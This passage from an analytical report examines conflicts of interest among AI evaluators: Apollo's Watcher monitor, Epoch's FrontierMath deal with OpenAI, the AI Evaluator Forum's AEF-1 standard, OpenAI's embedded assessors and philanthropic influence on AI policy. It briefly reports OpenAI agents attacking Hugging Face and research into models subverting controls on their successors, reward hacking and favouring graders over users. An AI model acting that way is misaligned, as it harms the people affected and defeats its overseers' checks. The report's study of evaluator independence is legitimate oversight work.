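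Investors usually want growth, and Apollo has tried to protect its mission from that pressure. It reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. It will add a second such seat if the board expands to six. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a prominent critic of OpenAI. He can raise objections that the other two directors would prefer to avoid, but they can outvote him unless his seat carries a veto.

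### Testing monitors while selling one

Apollo's main product is Watcher, a program that monitors coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. According to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, Watcher checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks risky ones. It works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, among others. Apollo describes the users as engineering teams at "agent-building scale-ups and multinational enterprises", so they may not include any company whose models it evaluates. But when it raised the money, it said it would give priority to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents.

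If a frontier AI company bought Watcher, Apollo could lose a second source of income by publishing a harsh evaluation. The rule against side payments would not prevent this, because it mentions grants and investments but not sales. Recusing individual staff would not help much either, since the whole company would have a conflict of interest.

A different conflict already exists, and it could make Apollo too harsh. Anthropic and OpenAI have built their own monitors for their coding agents, and in 2026 Apollo ran pilot projects to look for weaknesses in both. Apollo said it was working with OpenAI to mitigate the vulnerabilities it had found. Every flaw in a developer's built-in monitor gives customers a reason to buy Watcher, Apollo's competing monitor. Apollo might also learn how to improve its own product by testing a rival's. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a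 monitoring team made up of a research group and a product group that "feed into each other". This arrangement probably improves the software, but it makes it harder to keep what Apollo learns as an evaluator from the people who build the product.

There is a good argument for having the same firm build and test monitors. People who build monitors know how they fail, and a purely academic tester might miss weaknesses that appear only when thousands of engineers use a tool. Apollo also says it publishes its findings so that AI companies can improve their own monitors, which suggests it isn't only trying to beat them. A regulator could therefore still use Apollo's findings about a rival monitor, but should ask for reproducible evidence or a second opinion from an evaluator that doesn't sell a competing product.

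Buyers of Watcher face a smaller version of the same problem. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that the product detects 93% of severe failures and raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless actions. These figures come from the company selling the product, and outside evaluators exist to check this kind of evidence.

Apollo could also profit from the policies it recommends, which affects how to read its advice, though the advice may be right. It argues that outside evaluation of training runs should become standard, and its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, proposed steps against deceptive AI to the US Senate in September 2026. Apollo would be an obvious supplier if governments required such evaluations.

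### Epoch AI's donors and clients

Epoch has remained a non-profit and discloses more about its money than Apollo or METR. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with dates and amounts. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $47.8 million of the roughly $50 million listed since June 2022, or around 96%. Its largest grant, of $22.7 million, came in October 2026. The list leaves out small donors and income from clients, so Coefficient's share of the total budget is somewhat lower, but still far above the usual professional threshold for heavy reliance on one client.

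Epoch's clients include Google DeepMind and xAI, which commissioned model evaluations, and Anthropic, which commissioned a small pilot for a benchmark. Epoch's work for OpenAI includes an audit of benchmark data in 2026. It has also worked for the European AI Office, a British government department, investment firms and METR. Epoch describes each project in a few words but gives no prices, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is a large client. It may also omit work worth less than $30,000.

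Before taking on a project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid accidentally subsidising its clients, and puts any profit into its mission, mainly its public research. Epoch treats fees as a supplement to donations, whereas Apollo sees them as the way a mature evaluation industry should fund itself.

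Epoch doesn't lobby or recommend policies. It might estimate how many developers a proposed rule would affect and point out that the threshold must rise for the rule to stay narrow, but it wouldn't tell lawmakers whether to keep it narrow. This restraint makes its data easier to use for people who disagree about AI, and it removes one motive for distorting its numbers. Epoch still chooses what to measure, and its choices can draw attention to some problems over others.

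Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It reasons that these investments will gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most, giving it more to spend when AI is advancing quickly. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives an organisation that reports on the AI industry a stake in the industry's success. A diversified portfolio of AI stocks would probably include Alphabet, the parent of Epoch's client Google DeepMind. Under Apollo's rules, an employee with Alphabet shares would have to step aside from evaluating a Google model, but this remedy would not work for Epoch because the organisation itself holds the investments.

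### What OpenAI bought with FrontierMath

Epoch's best-known dispute over company money concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult maths problems announced in November 2024. The problems were new and unpublished, because a model that has seen the answers during training can score highly without being able to solve the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported. Epoch revealed the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

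Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could therefore study the test in advance.

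Epoch planned to test OpenAI's models on 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from all developers. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, wrote as though this holdout set already existed. The project's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that Epoch was still developing it and had not yet independently verified the score OpenAI had announced for o3. Glazer personally believed the score was legitimate.

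Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Critics replied that a verbal promise was hard to enforce and that OpenAI could benefit from the test without breaking the promise. It could run many experimental models on FrontierMath and keep whichever changes raised the score. None of the critics showed that OpenAI had done this.

### When contributors and the public found out

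More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. A contractor for Epoch, writing as Meemi, complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* (2025) that many of them had not known who was paying. Epoch had told them to keep the problems secret and not even discuss them by email, and Meemi thought most had assumed that only Epoch would use them. Some commenters said contributors might have refused if they had known their work could help OpenAI build more capable models.

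Epoch's explanation changed over the following days. Besiroglu first said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later clarified that the contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could name the company in public. Epoch had asked for that permission before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract had not stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch had told some of them but failed to do so systematically.

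The disclosure in December was also incomplete. Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", without mentioning that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the answers. For anyone judging the o3 score, this access mattered more than the funding. The public learned about both the ownership and the access in January, after Meemi's complaint.

Epoch apologised and contacted the mathematicians individually. It promised to disclose industry funding and data access publicly, and to tell future contributors about both before they take part, which lets anyone who objects to the terms decline. It now lists its work for OpenAI on its website. These changes deal with the secrecy, but OpenAI still owns the problems and has access to most of the solutions. Epoch also continued to work for OpenAI, which had already commissioned a set of harder problems.

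### Fees, free access and grants

A fee adds to an evaluator's dependence on a company for access, because the company can then withhold both the evidence and the money.

The best argument for fees is that they pay for more and better work. A company that spends billions on developing AI can fund a large team of evaluators, which leaves charitable money for research that no company would buy. But a paying client influences the work before it starts by deciding what to commission. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that outside evaluations often get their legitimacy from having no conflicts of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". An evaluator could report honestly on every question it was hired to study, but its clients might never commission work on the most important one.

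Refusing payment removes that commercial relationship, and it is easy for the public to understand. The non-profit evaluator Transluce takes no fee for its work inside OpenAI, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts credits from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others for using their models. Like METR's free tokens, these credits can amount to a subsidy. Someone also has to pay the evaluators' salaries, and when donors do, charity covers a cost that some of the world's richest companies could afford.

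Grants suit work that has no natural customer, such as Epoch's public data centre tracker, for which Coefficient Giving gave $2.74 million in March 2026. A donor who wants to understand AI risk has no obvious reason to prefer a good result for one company's model. But a donor can have strong opinions about which risks matter, and an organisation with one dominant donor may find them hard to ignore. Epoch could more easily do without any one of its listed AI company clients than without Coefficient.

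Epoch says it approached several potential funders for FrontierMath before reaching its agreement with OpenAI. One commenter on Meemi's post used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. If that is roughly right, a philanthropic donor could have paid for it, and Epoch could have kept the problems from every AI company. Donors have since paid for some related work. For example, Schmidt Sciences funded a pilot for a version of FrontierMath based on unsolved problems.

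An evaluator can reduce its dependence by combining all three kinds of support, as long as no single payer dominates. The organisations disclose too little for regulators to check this easily. METR names its donors but not how much they gave, Epoch gives amounts for its donors but not for its clients, and Apollo has named its investors without saying how much of the company they own.

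## The AI Evaluator Forum: written conditions for independence and the dispute over them

METR, Apollo and Epoch each wrote their own rules on money and conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators and related groups, has tried to write common rules for the field. It published a standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025 and an open letter on embedded evaluators in September 2026. Within three months of the letter, OpenAI had signed agreements that fell short of it in several ways, and a critic had published a list of gaps in AEF-1.

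### Members and overlapping roles

According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it. The Forum's twelve members, which describe themselves as "leading research organizations", include METR, the standards group Guidelight and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation.

Some of the forum's members have people in common. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, gives the example of Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Guidelight's chief executive, Page Hedley, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which manages a fund that supports METR. Bak-Coleman places many of the members in a single network of donors and staff, but makes an exception for the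 Center for Democracy & Technology.

Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists, and Hedley's time at OpenAI presumably taught him things that a standards group needs to know. It matters more when people write the rules they will work under. Accountants also write their own codes of ethics, but a body such as ICAEW can discipline a member who breaks its code. The Forum has less power than that, and in its own letter it calls for conditions like those in AEF-1 to become more standardised, codified and enforced.

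The letter lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. Transluce chairs the Forum and METR belongs to it, so their use of the standard is weak evidence of whether outsiders find it adequate.

### What AEF-1 requires

The standard's full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in for each evaluation. An organisation could therefore meet the standard in one project and fail it in the next, which suits a field where terms vary by contract.

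An evaluator that meets Section 2.2 can state that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", where the system provider is the company whose AI system the evaluator is assessing. The clause rules out the most obvious threat to independence, a company that runs its own assessor or controls its finances. It presumably allows an ordinary fee, because a client can pay an evaluator without controlling it. Apollo could then charge OpenAI a market price and still comply, although people might disagree about how large a client can become before its payments amount to control.

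Section 2.4 requires evaluators to clearly disclose any potential conflict of interest relevant to the evaluation. They must disclose equity interests, including any stake that a competitor of the system provider holds in the evaluator. They must also state whether anyone working on the evaluation is also working for the system provider or a direct competitor.

Evaluators also use AEF-1 to tell readers the terms on which they worked. Transluce has promised to do this for its project at OpenAI, where the terms cover payment, access and the company's power over publication. If enough evaluators report their terms in the same format, a regulator could compare Transluce's access at OpenAI with METR's at Anthropic and see which company had been more open, though the comparison would not improve either contract. The Forum described more fully what the terms should be in its September letter, which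 cites AEF-1 as one example of how to write them down.

### The September pledges

The Forum's letter followed a sudden change in the access companies were offering evaluators. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and the details alarmed both researchers and the public. Anthropic then pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, promising "employee-like access". The letter also links to posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. It counts five executives, including these three and Altman, among those calling for embedded evaluators.

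Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) set out the technical case for embedding. Outside evaluators had often tested only the final checkpoint, the version of a model that a company saves at the end of training and is about to release. The paper argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do serious damage in that time, for instance by trying to corrupt its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model alone does not assess them. Models may also notice that they are being tested.

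Apollo's commercial interest in embedding matters little here, because its main point is about timing. An evaluator who arrives just before release cannot examine what happened months earlier.

Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The roles are similar, but the nuclear regulator employs those inspectors, and plant owners cannot refuse them. An embedded evaluator has access only with the company's permission. A chief executive's social media post does not change that, and it does not specify who will qualify as an evaluator, what evaluators will see or what they may publish.

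### The five conditions in the Forum's letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared on 18 September, before most of the companies had settled these questions in contracts. It lists five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent. They should have full editorial control, and should disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on what they find.
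2. Each company should embed several organisations with expertise in different risks. Evaluators should be free to report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. A company may redact material only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
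4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for using reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that will continue after a harsh report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data that belongs to customers or other third parties. This covers systems, data, tools and offices, as well as candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

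The first condition bans only payment that depends on the findings, so it does not settle the disagreement between METR and Apollo over fees. It is stricter about other business with the company being evaluated. If a frontier AI company became a major customer for Watcher, Apollo's monitoring product, Apollo would have trouble meeting the condition in evaluations of that company.

The third condition is weaker than it looks because the letter's list of permitted reasons includes intellectual property and public safety. Anthropic could therefore probably have defended its redactions of METR's assessment under the Forum's terms, unless someone else had the authority to decide which interests were "critical".

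More than 100 people had signed the letter when the Forum published it, and Transluce later put the number above 200. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. Others lead or work for organisations that could expect to be embedded, among them Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, and Charles Foster of METR. All signed in a personal capacity. Evaluators have an obvious interest in asking companies to admit more evaluators, but they have less to gain from a limit on doing other business with those companies, so their support for that limit is more persuasive.

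The signatories did not present embedding as sufficient. They wanted companies to publish more and to give other independent researchers broader access too.

### OpenAI's first four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the four organisations "embedded assessors". Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

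Apollo Research has the most detailed assignment. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will study whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. Earlier joint work found that models could increasingly favour their graders' preferences over users' instructions over the course of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for good results. That finding gives Apollo a reason to study training as well as finished models.

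METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems that the company's own tests missed. METR would set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

Transluce has a narrower job and only six weeks, starting in early December. It will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded to score well). Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

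Goodfire will use its own software to help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz rightly thinks this looks much like contract work. Better tools may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator gains little from findings written mainly for the company's staff.

### What the assessors may see and publish

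Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It calls this openness about the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the deal.

Under a further rule, if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo's team something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI refused to attest. The rule is reasonable in purpose, since an employee can be wrong or may know only part of the story. But it also means that an employee's warning may never reach the public if no document supports it and OpenAI will not confirm it.

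Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it will have access to at least one of these. Apollo argued for embedding evaluators on the grounds that some of the worst dangers appear in such models, before release. Transluce could therefore find the kind of serious problem that embedded evaluators are meant to catch and be unable to describe it to a government or the public.

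The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take complaints to the committee directly. This comes close to the contact with the board that the Forum wanted. The committee's members have authority over OpenAI and can act on the findings if they are willing to.

OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", whereas the Forum would allow a company to redact only to protect a few named kinds of critical interest. OpenAI's wording covers almost everything that an embedded evaluator sees and an outside one does not. OpenAI did meet the Forum's wish for several evaluators with different expertise.

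### Critics of the access

Transluce acknowledged the gap in access before its work began, writing that its access was "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". The phrase "employee-like" came from Altman.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo is one of the two, but it can talk only to staff on a list that OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Von Arx also said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and invited readers to imagine an employee working under the same limits.

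These limits affect what an assessor can discover as well as how comfortably it can work. An assessor can use documents to answer questions it already knows to ask, but colleagues, Von Arx said, "tell you what you're missing". An engineer who worries about a training run is also less likely to say so if the company has to be notified first.

Tomek Korbak, formerly of OpenAI, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He argued that auditors need employee-level access and that OpenAI was instead hiring them to do specific jobs. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He was also one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, so he may have a grievance, but Transluce's own description of its access supports his factual point. Apollo's head of research made a similar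 complaint in December, after the work had begun.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It could have worked from the conditions the AI Evaluator Forum had published two months earlier, though no law or regulator had adopted them. The company also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme's area at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

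Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and he considers the partners credible, but he agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's 12 September pledge. Mowshowitz reads the omission as a sign that the company is retreating to the weaker commitment. The planned second phase with Transluce will be a better guide to OpenAI's intentions, because the company will no longer be able to explain narrow access by saying that the exercise is new.

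### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

The dispute with OpenAI is about whether a company will accept the Forum's conditions, but Bak-Coleman thinks the conditions themselves are too weak. After his first article on the Forum, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1, and he responded on 3 December. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) says that AEF-1 ignores a large literature on conflicts of interest. Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, and about a third are to work by people in the Forum's own circle.

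Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented family. Andy and his sister Ann start an AI company with money from their father. Andy gives Ann his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluator funded by their father's charity. While Andy is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace what he gave up. Andy also fears losing future evaluations if his report is harsh. He writes a favourable one and takes the job. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

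Section 2.4 sets a general duty to disclose any relevant conflict, and an honest evaluator in Andy's position would have to disclose several. But a general duty leaves evaluators to decide what is relevant. A checklist of specific ties is most useful when they are careless or have persuaded themselves that a tie is harmless.

Bak-Coleman's strongest objection concerns past and future jobs. The employment question covers only people who work for the company during the evaluation, so someone who left last month can answer "no". PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Bak-Coleman says that every conflict policy he has read considers in some way how recent an interest is, and he also points to the medical journal *JAMA*.

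He gives three cases involving Forum members. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then received credit for work on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his former job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its published safety documentation for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. METR also answered "no" on simultaneous employment in its assessment of Anthropic, despite one team member's job talks with the company.

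The METR assessment is the weakest of these examples because, although the question was poor, METR disclosed the job talks without being required to. Cunningham's case is a stronger example because METR answered the checklist as written and left out a tie that readers would want to know about. None of the three cases shows that a past or possible job changed a finding.

A rule like that of PNAS would be easy to adopt. It would not bar Cunningham from METR's work, and METR would lose no expertise by adding a line about his career. But a look-back period would not be enough for job offers, because the temptation comes from a possible future job, so the Forum would also need to ask about current negotiations. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already have a heading for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so at least one company regards the time around a job as relevant.

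On control, Bak-Coleman observes that section 2.2 mentions only the system provider. OpenAI could financially control an evaluator of Anthropic, or Anthropic an evaluator of OpenAI, without breaking that clause. He contrasts this with the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which count a tie as relevant if a company's product "competes for use with a product addressed in the document". A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects.

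The Forum's later letter partly closes this gap. It would stop frontier AI companies, including competitors, from owning or governing an embedded evaluator. The stricter wording would do more good in AEF-1, because that is the document evaluators fill in.

He sees family, friends and colleagues as another weak point. Ann is Andy's sister and the investor is their father, and people can care as much about a sibling's fortune as about their own. Requiring people to list every friendship would be unworkable in a field where most specialists know one another, but they could easily disclose that a parent or sibling founded the company under assessment.

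Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop evaluators from being influenced by the hope of future access, a pressure that METR has acknowledged. Disclosure hardly helps, because every evaluator worries about losing access. The Forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate, but the protections it names concern lawsuits and funding. A company that doesn't invite an evaluator back can say that it wanted different expertise. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't require anyone to disclose stakes that an evaluator's donors may hold in AI companies.

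He concludes that the evaluations are "clearly captured". His evidence would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since he documents ties and missing questions but no findings that changed because of them. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports also counts against the charge. But the Forum calls its document a standard for independence, so a reader who sees a completed checklist may reasonably assume that it covers a job the evaluator left the year before.

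New questions would not give the Forum the outside check that journals have. Evaluators complete the AEF-1 checklist about their own work and publish the result themselves. Journal authors also report their own conflicts, but an editor can query their answers and refuse to publish the paper.

### Goodfire and the checklist

Goodfire is a useful test because its ties run to two rival companies. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, as part of its Series A, an early round of funding from investors. In November 2026 Goodfire became an assessor of Anthropic's main competitor. Mowshowitz also cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If Goodfire applied AEF-1 to its work at OpenAI, the provisions on control and conflicts would give these results:

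| AEF-1 provision | Goodfire's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control by the system provider (2.2) | OpenAI reportedly considered a purchase, but Goodfire remained a separate company | No breach on the public facts |
| Control by a competitor (2.2) | Anthropic invested in 2025 | The clause does not apply, whatever power Anthropic has |
| Equity held by a competitor (2.4, item 3) | Anthropic may still own its stake | Goodfire must disclose the stake if Anthropic still has it |
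| Simultaneous employment (2.4, item 5) | The answer depends on the staff Goodfire sends | Goodfire must disclose anyone who also works for OpenAI or a direct competitor |
| Other relevant conflicts (2.4, general duty) | OpenAI's reported interest in buying the company | Goodfire should probably disclose it, but has to make that judgement itself |

Goodfire could therefore comply with these provisions by disclosing Anthropic's stake and continuing its work. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements establish the investment and the assessment, but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Section 2.2 would treat a small holding with no board seat the same way as a large one with a say in the company's strategy, although only the large one would matter much.

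The two ties could also bias Goodfire in opposite directions. It might be harsh on OpenAI to please Anthropic, its investor, or lenient because OpenAI is a customer that had wanted to buy it. Readers cannot assume that these pressures cancel out. Anthropic's investment also raises a confidentiality problem, since Goodfire's staff will see how OpenAI, a rival, trains its models. OpenAI presumably weighed that risk before giving them access.

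The Forum's letter is less clear than AEF-1 on this question. It says frontier AI companies should not own an embedded evaluator, but it does not say whether a minority stake counts as owning one. Its ban on other significant business could also apply if OpenAI pays for Goodfire's software or services beyond the assessment.

Under the heart associations' approach, Goodfire's researchers could measure what happens inside OpenAI's models, but an assessor in which no competitor of OpenAI holds a stake would draw the conclusions. METR and Transluce already work with OpenAI, but OpenAI has given each of them a different subject.

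## Philanthropic donors, donors' stakes in AI companies and the charge of partisanship

An advisory body that refuses company fees usually depends on donors, and several of the largest donors to AI safety own or once owned shares in AI companies. Critics say that these bodies serve their donors' investments or beliefs, or a political party. The bodies often reply that they are nonpartisan, but the word has a narrow meaning in US law that does not cover donors' investments or beliefs.

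### What the law asks of a nonpartisan charity

METR, the research organisation RAND and many similar bodies are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. They may not take part, directly or indirectly, in a campaign for or against a candidate for public office. According to the Internal Revenue Service's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, the ban covers donations to campaign funds and public statements for or against a candidate made on the organisation's behalf. A charity that breaks it can lose its tax exemption. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3)s and Campaign Activity* traces the ban to 1954, when Senator Lyndon Johnson added it to a tax bill on the Senate floor.

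The limit on lobbying is older and looser than the ban on campaigning. Since 1934 the law has required that "no substantial part" of a charity's activities be lobbying. A charity may urge lawmakers to pass or reject an AI bill, as long as lobbying remains a small part of its work. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under I.R.C. Section 501(c)* (2024) compares charities with social welfare groups under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby much more and can also do some campaigning.

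These rules allow a charity to publish research that helps one party's bill, hire only people who share one view of AI, and take nearly all its money from one donor, who can hold AI shares and spend on elections. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have provided most of the money that Coefficient Giving distributes. Moskovitz once announced that he was giving $20 million to help defeat Donald Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). His gift did not make any of his grantees legally partisan, but a Republican senator might still doubt their impartiality.

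### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient in November 2025, gave RAND about $15.5 million in 2023. The largest gift, $10.5 million in October, was for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, he divided it among a policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for research aimed at policymakers. Three later gifts on the same terms, of $2.5 million, $6 million and $2.5 million, brought the total to more than $26 million.

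A donor has little control over what any report concludes after a gift like this, but it has already chosen whom to trust with the money. Open Philanthropy knew Matheny well. He had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which received almost all its funding, $97 million, from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021.

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI, and had worked especially on the section that required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. Senator Ted Cruz drew on this account in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND official Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee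 in September 2023.

RAND's spokesperson said it had contributed initial recommendations for some provisions. He defended this as ordinary work for a think tank, which researches important topics and shares the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

The overlap between the testimony and the order suggests that RAND had influence, but it doesn't show whose interests that influence served. Alstott had also made the six recommendations in public, so opponents could have challenged them before the order appeared.

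Critics had stronger grounds for objecting to Matheny's own position than to the gifts. At the time of the order, he sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, while running an organisation that helped draft rules for the whole AI industry. Whatever his motives, an outsider could reasonably see a conflict of interest in that.

### The Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical backgrounds and helps place them in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for a year or two. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that the three senators leading work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had one of these fellows. Another fellow, in Senator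 Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay such salaries.

Lazzaro calls this influence covert, which seems too strong, since Horizon lists its fellows on its website. The underlying complaint is that the donor had an interest in the laws the fellows might help write. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

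Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and lets the offices that host fellows direct their work. It had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, and some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic views of AI.

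The placements are good evidence against a party bias. They are weaker evidence against a bias in beliefs, because people in both parties worry about AI. Two of Horizon's published profiles mention fellows' work on export controls for advanced chips, a policy that many of the funder's allies support. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on chip exports after hosting a fellow, but his office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write it. National security conservatives like Banks had their own reasons to want such a bill.

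Horizon's claim to have many donors is hard to check. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* record $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million. Another $14 million, almost half the total, came through two organisations that manage donor-advised funds. People can give through these accounts without being named in the filings, so outsiders cannot tell who provided that money.

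Congress does need the fellows' help. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, in which the grantmaker Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to its donors, notes that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government. Without fellows, congressional offices that lack technical staff will turn to company lobbyists. Congress could pay for fellows itself, which would end the dispute over the donor.

The Examiner raised a similar complaint in April 2026 about Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had brought from CSET to the White House under the 1970 law. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. In his case, though, the federal government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, so the donor did not pay for his work in office. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House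 staff". By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Anthropic's approval of the policy is weak evidence of capture.

### Who holds shares in what

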